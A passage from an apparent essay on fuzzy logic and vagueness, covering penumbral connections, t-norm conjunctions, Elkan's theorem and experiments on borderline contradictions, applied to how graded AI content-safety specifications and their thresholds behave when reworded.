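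These tables miss what Fine calls penumbral connection, the possibility that logical relations hold between indefinite sentences. Someone who understands "red" also understands "non-red", and if they move the boundary of one, they move the boundary of the other. Fine concludes that "no natural truth-value approach respects penumbral truths", meaning truths that depend on such relations. According to Bennett and Gomez Alvarez (2023), in *Vagueness in Predicates and Objects*, many people regard penumbral connections as essential to vagueness. The paper counts as penumbral connections both logical laws, such as the law that contradictions are false, and exclusions between words, such as "short" and "tall".

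Fine compares the mistake to building a logic of permission on the values "obligatory", "forbidden" and "indifferent". Drinking wine with dinner, driving home and singing are each allowed. Drinking wine and singing is also allowed, but drinking wine and driving home is not. So the status of each act alone doesn't determine the status of the two together.

Fine argues that adding more truth values doesn't help either. His argument extends to any scale on which a conjunction of two indefinite statements must be indefinite, and he counts theories based on degrees of truth among these. That holds for the Gödel and product rules, since the minimum and the product of two numbers strictly between 0 and 1 also lie strictly between 0 and 1, but not for the Łukasiewicz rule, which turns 0.5 and 0.5 into 0.

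### "Manipulative" and "merely persuasive"

Content policies also contain labels that exclude each other, as pink and red do. Suppose a policy sorts attempts to influence the user into "manipulative" and "merely persuasive", and the remark about the photographs is on the border. People may reasonably disagree about where to draw the line, but wherever they draw it, the remark falls on one side, so "manipulative and merely persuasive" is false. "Manipulative and harmful" is different because the two words concern separate questions, and one can sharpen both so that the wedding reply is a clear case of each.

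If the grader gives the reply degree 0.5 for all three words, the rules for "and" can't reflect this:

| Statement | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz | What Fine's reasoning requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "manipulative and manipulative" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | the same as "manipulative" |
| "manipulative and merely persuasive" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | false |
| "manipulative and harmful" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | indefinite |

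Every column has one number, repeated three times.

Beevers gives a similar example in *Vagueness, conditionals, and context-sensitivity*. Pete's new colleague can see that he is borderline hungry and borderline sleepy. "Pete is hungry and sleepy" seems borderline to her, but "Pete is hungry and full" seems clearly false, even though he is also borderline full.

All of this relies on the judgement that a borderline contradiction is false. Fine supports that judgement only with the word "surely", and experiments would have to test whether ordinary speakers agree. He does argue against the view that a borderline statement is both true and false. Making a vague statement more precise should preserve its truth value, but a borderline statement can be made precise in ways that make it true or in ways that make it false, so it was neither beforehand. He adds that the dispute may be purely verbal.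 A fuzzy logician could also reply that a degree of 0.5 is not the kind of truth value that has to be preserved when a statement is made more precise.

### The same degrees, two different answers

The argument does not need colours or even pairs of words that exclude each other. It works with "harmful" alone:

1. The reply is harmful to degree 0.5.
2. By standard negation, it is not harmful to degree 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.
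3. "And" is truth-functional, so some fixed function F gives the degree of every conjunction from the degrees of its two parts.
4. "Harmful and harmful" therefore has degree F(0.5, 0.5), and so does "harmful and not harmful".
5. "Harmful and harmful" only repeats that the reply is harmful, so its degree should be 0.5.
6. "Harmful and not harmful" is a contradiction, so its degree should be 0.
7. F(0.5, 0.5) cannot be both 0.5 and 0.

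Linglib, an online library of formalised linguistics, attributes this argument to the philosopher Hans Kamp, who published it the same year as Fine. The library presents it as a proof that no truth-functional "and" can both leave "φ and φ" at the value of φ and make borderline contradictions false.

The argument uses none of the t-norm axioms, so it also applies to uninorms and averages. It doesn't depend on the grader returning exactly 0.5 either. If the wedding reply is harmful to degree 0.4, then "not harmful" has degree 0.6. If the reply is also witty to degree 0.6, "harmful and witty" must have the same degree as "harmful and not harmful", even though a reply can be both harmful and witty.

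So anyone who wants to avoid the conclusion has to reject a premise. With standard negation, the Gödel rule keeps "harmful and harmful" at 0.5, but the contradiction is then half true as well. The Łukasiewicz rule makes the contradiction false, but it also makes "harmful and harmful" false. Residual negation changes the degree of "not harmful". Fine gives up truth-functionality. He calls a vague statement true if it is true under every way of making it completely precise, and "harmful and not harmful" is false under all of them. A specifier who takes this approach could still use degrees, with each degree measuring something like a probability or the share of these precise versions that are true. *Intransitivity and Vagueness*, for example, treats a degree as the average truth of a statement across the worlds that share one objective situation. This supports standard negation, but the degrees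 of a conjunction's parts no longer determine the degree of the whole.

### What the Łukasiewicz rule gets right

Under the Łukasiewicz rule, "harmful and not harmful" has degree a + (1 − a) − 1 = 0 for every a, and "harmful or not harmful" has degree a + (1 − a) = 1. These results hold only for the Łukasiewicz t-norm and its t-conorm. The weak connectives, minimum and maximum, give 0.5 for both statements when a is 0.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that "φ or not φ" is not valid in any t-norm logic, but "or" there means the maximum.

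The rule also handles comparisons between two replies. Suppose reply A recommends a six-day fast and reply B a five-day fast, and the two are otherwise alike. Whatever limit one sets on fasting, it can't make the five-day fast harmful and the six-day fast acceptable. So "reply B is harmful and reply A is not" should be false, even if both replies are borderline. With a and b for the degrees of harm of A and B, the Łukasiewicz rule gives

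max(0, b + (1 − a) − 1) = max(0, b − a),

which is 0 whenever A is at least as harmful as B. If A is harmful to degree 0.5 and B to degree 0.4, the Gödel rule gives 0.4 and the product rule gives 0.2. Both rules therefore give some credit to an ordering that no sharp line could produce.

This is an advantage because people who write safety requirements often compare replies, for instance to prove that a filter never passes the worse of two drafts while blocking the milder one. If B is the more harmful reply, the value b − a is a reasonable measure of how much room there is for a threshold between them.

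The rule causes trouble because it treats every pair of clauses this way. Suppose, as before, that ten content policies set fasting limits from one day to ten, and that the degree of harm is the share of policies that forbid a fast. A six-day fast is then harmful to degree 0.5 and a seven-day fast to degree 0.6. Only the policy with the six-day limit forbids the seven-day fast and allows the six-day fast, while five policies forbid both. The table shows the degree each rule gives the two statements.

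| Statement | Clause degrees | Share of policies | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "seven days is harmful and six is not" | 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| "seven days is harmful and so is six" | 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The Łukasiewicz rule gives the right degree for the comparison but one that is far too low for "both are harmful". The Gödel rule gives the right degree for "both are harmful" but one that is far too high for the comparison. The product rule gets both wrong. This example contains no contradiction, so even a specifier who considers half-true contradictions harmless has to deal with the problem.

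### What the repair costs

The Łukasiewicz rule in effect assumes that any two clauses exclude each other as far as their degrees allow, which is a bad assumption for unrelated clauses. A reply that is manipulative to degree 0.5 and harmful to degree 0.5 is "manipulative and harmful" to degree 0, the same as a reply that is clearly neither. The blob in Fine's example is "pink and small" to degree 0, so the rule treats a borderline case as clearly not pink and small.

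Suppose an operator sends a reply to a human reviewer if it is "manipulative and harmful" to at least 0.3. A reply that is manipulative to degree 0.6 and harmful to degree 0.6 gets 0.6 under the Gödel rule, 0.36 under the product rule and 0.2 under the Łukasiewicz rule, so it skips review only under the Łukasiewicz rule. That rule was the strictest of the three for the requirement "not manipulative and not harmful". Adopting it to get rid of contradictions therefore also changes which replies the reviewers see, and a low degree for "manipulative and harmful" no longer means that the reply is nearly free of at least one of the two.

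The rule also depends on the grader when two terms exclude each other without the word "not". If one classifier rates the remark about the photographs manipulative to degree 0.7 and another rates it merely persuasive to degree 0.6, then "manipulative and merely persuasive" has degree 0.3. The degree is 0 only if the two ratings add up to at most 1, and training the classifiers separately does not ensure that. The specifier can avoid this by training one classifier for "manipulative" and computing "merely persuasive" as 1 minus its output. Fine's remark about boundaries that shift together then holds by construction, though the rule's drawback for unrelated clauses remains.

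### What residual negation costs

With residual negation, a contradiction has degree 0 by definition under all three t-norms. With the Gödel rule, residual negation also meets both requirements from the argument above. For a reply that is harmful to degree 0.5, "harmful and harmful" stays at 0.5, and "harmful and not harmful" is 0 because the reply is now "not harmful" to degree 0.

Under the Gödel and product rules, "not harmful" drops to 0 at the slightest trace of harm. This removes the half-true contradiction but distorts other compounds. If the pancake recipe is harmful to degree 0.01 because people occasionally burn themselves on a pan, then the truism that it is "harmful or not harmful" is true only to degree 0.01 under either rule.

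Residual negation can also distort comparisons. Suppose the instructions for poisoning a neighbour are harmful to degree 1 and a pancake recipe is harmful to degree 0.01. Standard negation gives "the instructions for poisoning a neighbour are harmful and the pancake recipe is not" a degree of 0.99 under all three rules. Residual negation gives it 0 under the Gödel and product rules.

Residual negation also doesn't help with "manipulative and merely persuasive", which contains no "not". The specifier could define "merely persuasive" as the residual negation of "manipulative", but then a reply with any trace of manipulation would be "merely persuasive" to degree 0. For "harmful", residual negation brings back the sharp line that degrees were supposed to remove, and draws it between zero harm and any harm.

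### Choosing an "and" for each pair of clauses

A fuzzy logician can reply that nobody has to use the same "and" everywhere. Fermüller (2010), in a review of Nicholas Smith's book on vagueness, *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth*, points out that Petr Hájek and his colleagues study a broad family of logics and regard different truth functions for "and" as equally valid candidate models for different phenomena in natural language. On this view, it is unsurprising that no single function fits both "pink and red" and "pink and small".

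In the wedding example, the specifier could use the weak conjunction (the minimum) for "manipulative and manipulative", the Łukasiewicz t-norm for "manipulative and merely persuasive" and the product for "manipulative and harmful". These give 0.5, 0 and 0.25, which match what Fine's reasoning requires. This is a good way to write a short specification, but the specifier can no longer use the fuzzy logic to discover that two clauses conflict, and has to know this beforehand to choose the right connective.

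This gets laborious quickly. Twenty clauses have 190 pairs, and somebody has to decide whether the clauses in each pair overlap, conflict or are unrelated. Brackets also matter, because a mixture of connectives is not associative. Suppose three clauses have degrees 0.3, 0.8 and 0.8. Joining the first two with the minimum and then adding the third with the Łukasiewicz t-norm gives 0.3 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.1. Joining the last two with the Łukasiewicz t-norm and then adding the first with the minimum gives min(0.3, 0.6) = 0.3.

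Negating a clause can also change which connective is right. For the two fasts, the minimum was right for "both are harmful", but the Łukasiewicz t-norm was right for "one is harmful and the other is not". So an editor who changes "harmful" to "not harmful" in one clause may also have to change the "and", which is easy to forget.

Worse, the relation between two words can change with the conversation. Beevers adds a friend called Fred to the story about Pete. Fred knows that Pete has a hormonal condition that makes him sleepy whenever he is hungry, so "if Pete's hungry, then he's sleepy" seems clearly true when Fred says it. But then "Pete is hungry and not sleepy" must be clearly false. The new colleague, who doesn't know about the condition, rightly found that same sentence borderline.

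Beevers concludes that Fred and the colleague are both right in their own contexts, because an assertion like Fred's can itself make a penumbral connection hold. If Fred were mistaken, nobody could know a conditional like his without first ruling out that Pete is borderline hungry and borderline sleepy, which is far too demanding. If the colleague were mistaken, she couldn't tell whether "hungry and not sleepy" is borderline until she had learned about Pete's hormones, which also seems wrong.

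For most users, "manipulative" and "harmful" are separate matters, and a reply that is borderline on both is borderline "manipulative and not harmful". But suppose the man has told the chatbot that he stops eating whenever somebody plays on his vanity. If the reply is manipulative in this conversation, it is harmful, so "manipulative and not harmful" is clearly false. The two clauses may have the same degrees in both conversations, and a specification with one fixed connective would then give both the same result. To get both cases right, the specifier would have to let the connective depend on the conversation. It would be simpler to have the grader read the conversation and rate "manipulative and not harmful" as a single clause, but then the logic would no longer compute its degree from the two parts.

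## Do logically equivalent specifications of harm get the same degree?

Suppose a chatbot tells a runner how to space out painkillers before a race, and the grader rates the reply "not harmful" to degree 0.9. The operator has one team for medical conversations and another for everything else, so an editor rewrites the requirement "not harmful" as "(not harmful and medical) or (not harmful and not medical)". In ordinary logic this changes nothing, because every conversation is either medical or not. But this conversation is borderline, medical to degree 0.5. The new wording gets 0.5 under the Gödel rule, about 0.70 under the product rule and 0.8 under the Łukasiewicz rule. (All degrees in this section are illustrations.)

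The editor could also have written one rule per team: "if the conversation is medical, the reply is not harmful" and "if it is not medical, the reply is not harmful". With "if A, then B" computed as "not A, or B", the two rules together are also equivalent to "not harmful" in ordinary logic. A policy that states "not harmful" twice is equivalent too.

| Wording | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
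| "not harmful" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| split into two cases joined by "or" | 0.5 | 0.698 | 0.8 |
| split into two conditionals joined by "and" | 0.9 | 0.903 | 1 |
| "not harmful and not harmful" | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.8 |

Under all three rules, splitting with "or" never raises the degree and splitting with "and" never lowers it. The two splits can differ by the whole scale. If the reply is "not harmful" to degree 0.5 and the conversation is medical to degree 0.5, the Łukasiewicz rule gives 0.5 for the plain wording, 0 for the cases joined with "or" and 1 for the conditionals joined with "and".

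The Gödel rule has a different problem. Suppose a reply in the same borderline conversation is clearly harmful, so "not harmful" has degree 0. Each conditional still gets max(0.5, 0) = 0.5, only because it is unclear which team's rule applies. The pair therefore gets 0.5, and an operator with a threshold of 0.5 would send the reply.

Further splits can lower the degree even more. If the editor also splits by whether the user is a minor, and that is borderline too, there are four cases, each joining a clause at 0.9 with two at 0.5. For the painkiller reply, the Gödel rule still gives 0.5 and the product rule gives 0.64. The Łukasiewicz rule gives 0, because the clauses' shortfalls from 1 add up to 1.1 in each case.

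Repetition is the most common of these changes in practice. The general principles of a long policy may forbid advice that could injure the user, and its chapter on health may forbid it again. If the clause has degree 0.9, the combined degree of its repetitions falls below 0.5 at the seventh mention under the product rule and at the sixth under the Łukasiewicz rule. Deleting the duplicates therefore makes the policy more lenient, although readers would say that the rules are the same.

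### Which laws survive

The case split takes two steps in ordinary logic. First, "not harmful" becomes "not harmful, and (medical or not medical)", which means the same if "medical or not medical" is always true. Second, the "and" distributes over the "or".

Under the Gödel rule, the degree falls from 0.9 to 0.5 at the first step, because "medical or not medical" has degree 0.5 and min(0.9, 0.5) = 0.5. The second step leaves it unchanged. Under the Łukasiewicz rule, "medical or not medical" has degree 1, so the degree stays at 0.9 at the first step and falls to 0.8 at the second. Under the product rule, it falls to 0.675 at the first step and rises to 0.698 at the second.

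The table lists the main laws of ordinary logic, with standard negation and the matching t-conorm for "or".

| Law | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order and grouping of clauses make no difference | holds | holds | holds |
| Double negation: "not not A" equals A | holds | holds | holds |
| De Morgan: "not (A or B)" equals "not A and not B" | holds | holds | holds |
| Idempotence: "A and A" equals A | holds | fails | fails |
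| Distributivity: "A and (B or C)" equals "(A and B) or (A and C)" | holds | fails | fails |
| Non-contradiction: "A and not A" has degree 0 | fails | fails | holds |
| Excluded middle: "A or not A" has degree 1 | fails | fails | holds |

No other t-norm has "holds" in every row. Suppose A has degree a, and B and C are both clearly true. Then "A and (B or C)" has degree a, while "(A and B) or (A and C)" has the same degree as "A or A". For distributivity to hold, "A or A" must therefore have degree a for every a, which is true only if "or" is the maximum. The same reasoning singled out the minimum for "and". But with the maximum, "A or not A" is only half true, rather than fully true, when A is half true.

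No t-norm always preserves the degree of a specification when it is split into cases. Suppose "not harmful" is split into "medical and not harmful" or "not medical and not harmful", and the conversation is medical to degree 0.5. If a reply is not harmful to degree 1, both cases have degree 0.5, so "or" must turn 0.5 and 0.5 into 1 to keep the whole at degree 1. By De Morgan's law, "and" must then turn 0.5 and 0.5 into 0. But then, for a reply that is not harmful to degree 0.5, both cases have degree 0, so the whole has degree 0 instead of 0.5.

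Using an "and" and an "or" that do not match avoids this problem. If "and" multiplies and "or" adds (up to a limit of 1), the painkiller reply gets 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.9. The split leaves the result unchanged for any degree of "medical", because a × m + a × (1 − m) = a. However, De Morgan's law no longer holds. The wedding reply would be "not manipulative and not harmful" to degree 0.42 but "not (manipulative or harmful)" to degree 1 − (0.3 + 0.4) = 0.3. Splitting into conditionals also still fails, since it gives the painkiller reply 1 instead of 0.9.

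### Elkan's theorem

What if the specifier simply insists that equivalent wordings get equal degrees? The computer scientist Elkan (1993), in *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic*, showed what follows. His definition has four conditions on the degree t of a statement:

1. t(A and B) = min(t(A), t(B)).
2. t(A or B) = max(t(A), t(B)).
3. t(not A) = 1 − t(A).
4. t(A) = t(B) if A and B are logically equivalent.

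"Logically equivalent" meant equivalent in classical two-valued logic. The theorem is that, under these conditions, any two statements have either the same degree or degrees that add up to 1.

The proof uses two classical ways of writing "if A, then B":

- "not (A and not B)"
- "B, or (not A and not B)"

If A and B have degrees a and b, then by the first three conditions the first wording has degree max(1 − a, b) and the second has degree max(b, min(1 − a, 1 − b)). In the wedding reply, "manipulative" (A) has degree 0.3 and "harmful" (B) has degree 0.4, so the two wordings have degrees 0.7 and 0.6. The fourth condition requires these to be equal, so it rules out assigning 0.3 and 0.4 to A and B.

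More generally, the two wordings differ exactly when a < b < 1 − a. In that case the first has degree 1 − a, which is larger than both b and 1 − b, and the second has the larger of b and 1 − b. So the fourth condition forbids every pair of degrees in that region. The equivalence also holds with A and B exchanged, or with "not A" in place of A, and these versions forbid further pairs:

- exchanging A and B forbids b < a < 1 − b;
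- putting "not A" for A forbids 1 − a < b < a;
- putting "not B" for A and A for B forbids 1 − b < a < b.

If one draws a and b as the sides of a unit square, the two diagonals cut the square into four triangles, and each forbidden region fills one of them. Only the diagonals are left, where b = a or b = 1 − a. (Elkan's own proof covers the square with eight smaller triangles.)

So if one statement has degree 0.3, every other statement has degree 0.3 or 0.7. If any statement is clearly true, with degree 1, every statement has degree 0 or 1, and the grader may as well return yes or no.

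The theorem concerns the minimum and maximum, but switching to the product or Łukasiewicz rule doesn't avoid the problem. Elkan cites a more general result by Didier Dubois and Henri Prade that covers any continuous connectives. For t-norms, a small extension of Hans Kamp's argument about "harmful and harmful" is enough. Let a be the lower of the degrees of "harmful" and "not harmful". By monotonicity, the degree of "harmful and not harmful" is at least that of the lower clause joined to itself by "and". Repeating a clause is logically equivalent to stating it once, so that degree should be a. But a contradiction should have degree 0, so a is 0 and the other degree is 1.

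Requiring equal degrees only for statements that are equivalent in a weaker logic doesn't help much either. Intuitionistic logic does not include the law of excluded middle, but Elkan showed that the degrees still collapse with this weaker requirement, because the law's double negation remains provable.

### The reply of the fuzzy logicians

A revised version of the article appeared a year later, with a long set of responses, as *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic* (Elkan, Berenji and colleagues, 1994). Most of the fuzzy logicians who responded were annoyed. They did not dispute that the four conditions together force two values, but they denied that anyone in the field had ever seriously accepted the fourth. Dubois and Prade, writing with Philippe Smets, gave a counterexample to the equivalence: with A at degree 0 and B at 0.5, one wording has degree 1 and the other 0.5. Lotfi Zadeh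 traced the problem to the law of excluded middle, which fails for the minimum and maximum. Elkan's second wording, "B, or (not A and not B)", contains that law because it is the same, by distributivity, as "(not A or B) and (B or not B)". Enrique Ruspini concluded that Elkan had found only that fuzzy logic and classical logic are different systems.

George Klir and Bo Yuan also objected that the revised theorem assumes one equivalence, but its proof uses eight. One equivalence implies only that a + b ≥ 1 or b ≤ a. They are right about the wording, but the objection barely weakens the theorem, since anyone who accepts the equivalence as a law of logic accepts it for all statements, including negated ones.

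On their view, two formulas of fuzzy logic are equivalent if they have the same degree whatever degrees their parts have. Elkan's fourth condition, that equivalent formulas have the same degree, then holds by definition and adds nothing. If "equivalent" instead has its classical meaning, the condition allows at most two different degrees. A reviewer of *Elkan's theoretical argument, reconsidered* (2001) accordingly called the original result "almost obvious".

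In *Can We Enforce Full Compositionality in Uncertainty Calculi?* (1994), Dubois and Prade distinguish degrees of partial truth, which apply to gradual statements such as "John is tall", from degrees of uncertainty about statements that are simply true or false. If John is 1.75 metres tall, we can know his height exactly and still call him tall to degree 0.5. Partial truth can be truth-functional, but uncertainty can't be truth-functional for all the connectives at once.

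To see why, suppose the chatbot knows nothing about the health of the man with the wedding. It is entirely possible that he is diabetic and entirely possible that he isn't, but impossible that he is both. It is also entirely possible that he is left-handed, and entirely possible that he is both diabetic and left-handed. Each part has possibility 1 in both pairs, but the first conjunction has possibility 0 and the second has possibility 1. Possibility theory, which Dubois and Prade helped to develop, therefore has only an upper bound for "A and B", the smaller of the possibilities of A and B. The possibility of "A or B" is exactly the larger of the two.

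In *Possibility Theory, Probability Theory and Multiple-Valued Logics* (2001), Dubois and Prade trace the whole controversy to a confusion between degrees of belief and degrees of truth. Even yes-or-no belief is not truth-functional. Suppose we believe only what follows from what we know, and we don't know whether a man is diabetic or whether he is left-handed. We believe neither "he is diabetic" nor "he is not diabetic", but we do believe that one or the other is true. We also believe neither "he is diabetic" nor "he is left-handed", but in this case we don't believe the disjunction. They argue that forcing beliefs to be truth-functional at worst leaves only the degrees 0 and 1, and at best gives a tool that can't express much.

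This answers some well-known objections. Christopher deSilva and Yianni Attikiouzel, who also responded to Elkan, imagine a plane crash after which John Doe is alive to degree 0.5. Using the minimum for "and" then makes him "both dead and alive" to degree 0.5. But John Doe is either dead or alive, and we don't know which, so the 0.5 expresses uncertainty and the minimum is the wrong operation to apply to it.

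For a specification of harm, the strength of this reply depends on what the grader's numbers mean. If the 0.5 for "medical" means that the conversation is partly about medicine and partly about running, then "medical or not medical" may reasonably be less than fully true, and the specifier accepted the drop from 0.9 to 0.5 by choosing the Gödel rule. If the 0.5 means that the classifier cannot tell whether the user is a nurse, the statement is either true or false. Splitting the specification on that statement should then leave the degree unchanged, and by Dubois and Prade's own argument none of the three rules applies. Safety classifiers often produce this second kind of number.

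How people use the specification also matters. Elkan thought his theorem caused no problems for the fuzzy controllers in camcorders and car transmissions. He noted that these typically have fewer than a hundred rules, that the rules aren't chained together, and that nobody has a reason to rewrite them using logical laws. He expected trouble in larger systems that reason over many steps. Hamid Berenji, a NASA researcher, replied that some controllers already reason in several stages, and Serchuk, in *Elkan's 'Paradox' and the Correctness of Fuzzy Logic*, rejects the distinction between controllers and expert systems as unfounded. Serchuk adds, however, that rejecting Elkan's argument doesn't by itself justify using fuzzy logic for vagueness, and that its advocates still need to make a positive case for it. Whoever is right about controllers, people do rewrite content policies, as when lawyers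 split clauses and editors merge them.

### Wording as part of the meaning

The wording of a fuzzy specification is part of its meaning. Two logically equivalent policies can lead to different replies, and a verified bound applies only to the formula as written. If a proof shows that "not harmful" never falls below 0.9, the equivalent formula that splits it into medical and non-medical cases with "or" is guaranteed a degree of only 0.5 under the Gödel rule, about 0.70 under the product rule and 0.8 under the Łukasiewicz rule, unless something is known about the degree of "medical".

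Some edits never change the degree. Under all three rules, an editor can reorder clauses, regroup clauses joined by the same connective, cancel double negations, and push "not" inside brackets by De Morgan's laws. Under the Gödel rule, the editor can also delete duplicate clauses and distribute "and" over "or". Software that simplifies a formula before verifying it must make only these edits, but a tool built for classical logic will also make others.

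Other edits change the degree in a known direction, which is often enough. Repeating a clause joined by "and", or splitting it into cases joined by "or", can only lower its degree. A lower bound proved for the longer wording therefore also holds for the shorter one, as long as the clause is not under a "not" or in the condition of an "if". Splitting a clause into conditionals raises its degree, so a lower bound proved for the conditionals may not hold for the plain requirement.

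Burhan Türksen, another of the respondents in Elkan and colleagues, would report the disagreement between wordings as an interval. Every compound of ordinary logic can be written in two standard forms, an "or" of "and"s and an "and" of "or"s, and Türksen takes their degrees as the ends of the interval. For the wedding reply, "manipulative and harmful" gets 0.3 in the first form and 0.4 in the second under the Gödel rule, so its degree lies between 0.3 and 0.4. An operator could then require the lower end to clear the threshold. Unlike a single number, the interval shows that the wordings disagree, though it covers only two of the many possible wordings.

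Classical rewriting never changes the verdict in one setting, where the specifier uses the minimum, the maximum and standard negation, passes whatever gets more than 0.5, and has a grader that never returns exactly 0.5. The minimum of two degrees is above 0.5 exactly when both degrees are, the maximum is above 0.5 exactly when at least one degree is, and 1 − a is above 0.5 exactly when a is below it. Rounding every part to 0 or 1 before combining them therefore gives the same verdict as rounding afterwards, and all classical laws hold on 0 and 1. Dubois, Prade and Smets cite a related result that R.C.T. Lee published in 1972. If "A or B" and "not A or C" both have degrees above 0.5, then "B or C", which follows from them in classical logic, has a degree between theirs.

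Logically equivalent wordings are guaranteed to pass the same replies only when the threshold is 0.5. If the conversation is medical to degree 0.4, the painkiller reply gets 0.9 in the plain wording and 0.6 when the wording is split into cases. It passes under both at a threshold of 0.5, but only under the plain wording at 0.8. An operator who keeps to 0.5 could ask the grader for a yes or no instead, because the degrees then don't affect which replies pass.

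## Do people judge borderline contradictions to be false?

Kit Fine supported the claim that a borderline contradiction is false with little more than the word "surely", and Hans Kamp's argument about "harmful and harmful" relies on the same claim. *Contradictions at the borders* (Ripley, 2011) quotes other philosophers who take the claim for granted and finds little argument for it from any of them. If these philosophers are right about how people talk, ordinary speakers should reject "harmful and not harmful" as firmly for the wedding reply as for a pancake recipe.

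A fuzzy logician's prediction depends on the rule for "and". "A and not A" can reach 0.5 under the Gödel rule and 0.25 under the product rule, but it is always 0 under the Łukasiewicz rule, which matches Fine's account here. All three rules also imply that nobody should judge a conjunction truer than its less true part. The relevant experiments used words such as "tall", "near" and "rich", not "harmful".

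### Where "tall" stops

Bonini and colleagues published an early experiment on vague words in 1999. According to Alxatib and Pelletier's *The Psychology of Vagueness* (2011), it involved 652 students at Italian universities. One group gave the smallest height that makes it true to say that a man is tall, and the other gave the greatest height that makes it false. In the first round the averages were 178.3 cm and 167.2 cm, so on average neither group's answer covered the heights in between. The same pattern appeared for other words, including "dangerous" as applied to cities with a given number of crimes per year, which is the closest any of these experiments came to testing judgments about harm.

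Bonini's group concluded that people treat "tall" as having a sharp boundary whose location they don't know, and that they are cautious near it. Degrees of truth would fit the gap just as well, and the questionnaire may have caused part of it. Serchuk, Hargreaves and Zach (2011), in *Vagueness, Logic and Use*, point out that the students had to give a height at or above which a man can truly be called tall. Somebody who thinks tallness starts at 170 cm can truthfully write 200. When the three researchers asked students in Calgary and Toronto a clearer question, the results differed greatly and did not support the original conclusion.

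Bonini's group also derived "n is tall and n is not tall" from the view that borderline statements are neither true nor false, and used this as an argument against the view. They treated that sentence as absurd without testing whether speakers agree.

### "Tall and not tall"

Alxatib and Pelletier did test it. They showed 76 undergraduates a picture of five men in a police line-up, between 5 feet 4 and 6 feet 6 tall. For each man the students marked four statements "true", "false" or "can't tell", with all twenty statements in random order. The man of 5 feet 11 was the borderline case, and these are the percentages for him:

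| Statement | True | False | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| "tall" | 46.1 | 44.7 | 9.2 |
| "not tall" | 25.0 | 67.1 | 7.9 |
| "tall and not tall" | 44.7 | 40.8 | 14.5 |
| "neither tall nor not tall" | 53.9 | 42.1 | 3.9 |

More students called the contradiction true than false. They accepted it most often for the borderline man and less often as the cases became clearer, so they weren't simply careless about contradictions.

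The Gödel rule makes a contradiction false at the ends of the scale and half true in the middle. Reading these results as support for it means treating the share of students who say "true" as a degree of truth. Alxatib and Pelletier reject that reading because of how individual students answered. Of the 34 who accepted "tall and not tall", 11 had marked both "tall" and "not tall" as false. Under the Gödel rule, all three statements have degree 0.5 for a perfectly borderline man, so a student who calls a half-true statement false should have called all three false.

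Besides those 11, another 19 of the 34 marked one part true and the other false but still accepted the whole. So 30 of the 34 accepted a conjunction while denying at least one of its parts. If "true" means a high degree and "false" a low one, no t-norm allows this, and replacing the minimum with the product or the Łukasiewicz rule can only lower the conjunction's expected degree.

Alxatib and Pelletier explain the pattern with precisifications, the permissible ways of drawing a sharp line. They suggest that a vague word has a strict reading, on which it must apply on every permissible line, and a loose reading, on which one permissible line is enough. Hearers normally prefer the strict reading because it is more informative, so they judge a man of 5 feet 11 to be neither "tall" nor "not tall". But "tall and not tall" can't be true of anyone on the strict reading. Hearers assume that the speaker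 meant something by it, so they switch to the loose reading and understand "tall on some lines and not on others", which is true of the man.

Serchuk and colleagues collected relevant data for a different purpose. The strict reading of "rich" is close to "definitely rich", so people who hear the plain word strictly should give both the same answer. The survey described a woman as somewhere between clearly rich and clearly non-rich, or between clearly heavy and clearly non-heavy. Only 39% of the students asked about "rich" and 24% of those asked about "heavy" gave the same answer with and without "definitely". In another experiment, though, separate groups of students gave the boundary of a word and the boundary of its "definitely" version, and the two did not differ significantly in three of the five usable comparisons. Speakers therefore seem able to use the strict reading, but they don't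 seem to do so automatically.

### "Near the square and not near the square"

Ripley offered a finer scale. He showed 149 undergraduates at the University of North Carolina seven pairs of a circle and a square, with the circle as far away as the screen allowed in the first pair and touching the square in the last. Each student rated one sentence for all seven pairs, from 1 ("disagree") to 7 ("agree"). There were four versions of the sentence:

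- "The circle is near the square and it isn't near the square."
- "The circle both is and isn't near the square."
- "The circle neither is near the square nor isn't near the square."
- "The circle neither is nor isn't near the square."

If ratings are converted to degrees by subtracting 1 and dividing by 6, the highest rating a contradiction can get is 4 under the Gödel rule, 2.5 under the product rule, and 1 under the Łukasiewicz rule. With standard negation, the "neither" sentences have the same limits.

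The average rating was just above 2 for the clear cases at either end and rose to 4.1 for the third pair. The 4.1 averages over students who disagreed about which pair was the borderline one, so it supports the Gödel rule less strongly than it seems to. Ripley also took each student's highest rating, wherever it occurred. These ratings averaged 5.3, more than half were 6 or 7, and the most common was 7, full agreement.

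For example, suppose three raters each fully agree that one fast is "harmful and not harmful" and fully disagree for the other fasts, but one picks the four-day fast, another the five-day fast and the third the six-day fast. Each of these fasts then gets ratings of 7, 1 and 1, which average 3. That average could be mistaken for a sign of mild, widespread doubt, though none of the raters is in doubt.

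Only 14 of the 149 students gave a rating of 1 throughout, as Fine and the Łukasiewicz rule would both require. A majority, 76, gave ratings that rose to a peak somewhere in the middle and then fell. Another 40 gave ratings that only rose or only fell from one end to the other, perhaps because they paid attention to only half of the sentence. So the Łukasiewicz rule, which prevents contradictions from being half true, fits these answers worst.

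A fuzzy logician could say that a student who circles 7 is only half asserting the sentence. Ripley does not rule this out, but notes that a student who fully asserts a sentence would presumably also circle 7, in which case the scale cannot measure the degrees the theory is about. The fuzzy logician could also say that the students were mistaken, but would then have to explain why so many made the same mistake about a circle they could plainly see.

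Ripley thinks two other explanations do better. According to one, the standard for "near" shifts while the student is judging the sentence, so the student never accepts a real contradiction. In "Mona sees you, and Louie sees you", "you" can refer to two people, because the speaker may turn to a different person halfway through. "Mona sees you, and Louie does too" doesn't allow that. If "near" worked the same way, students should have agreed less with the shortened sentences, in which "near the square" occurs only once. Ripley found no significant difference, so the standard would have to shift as students judge the sentence, not as they read the words.

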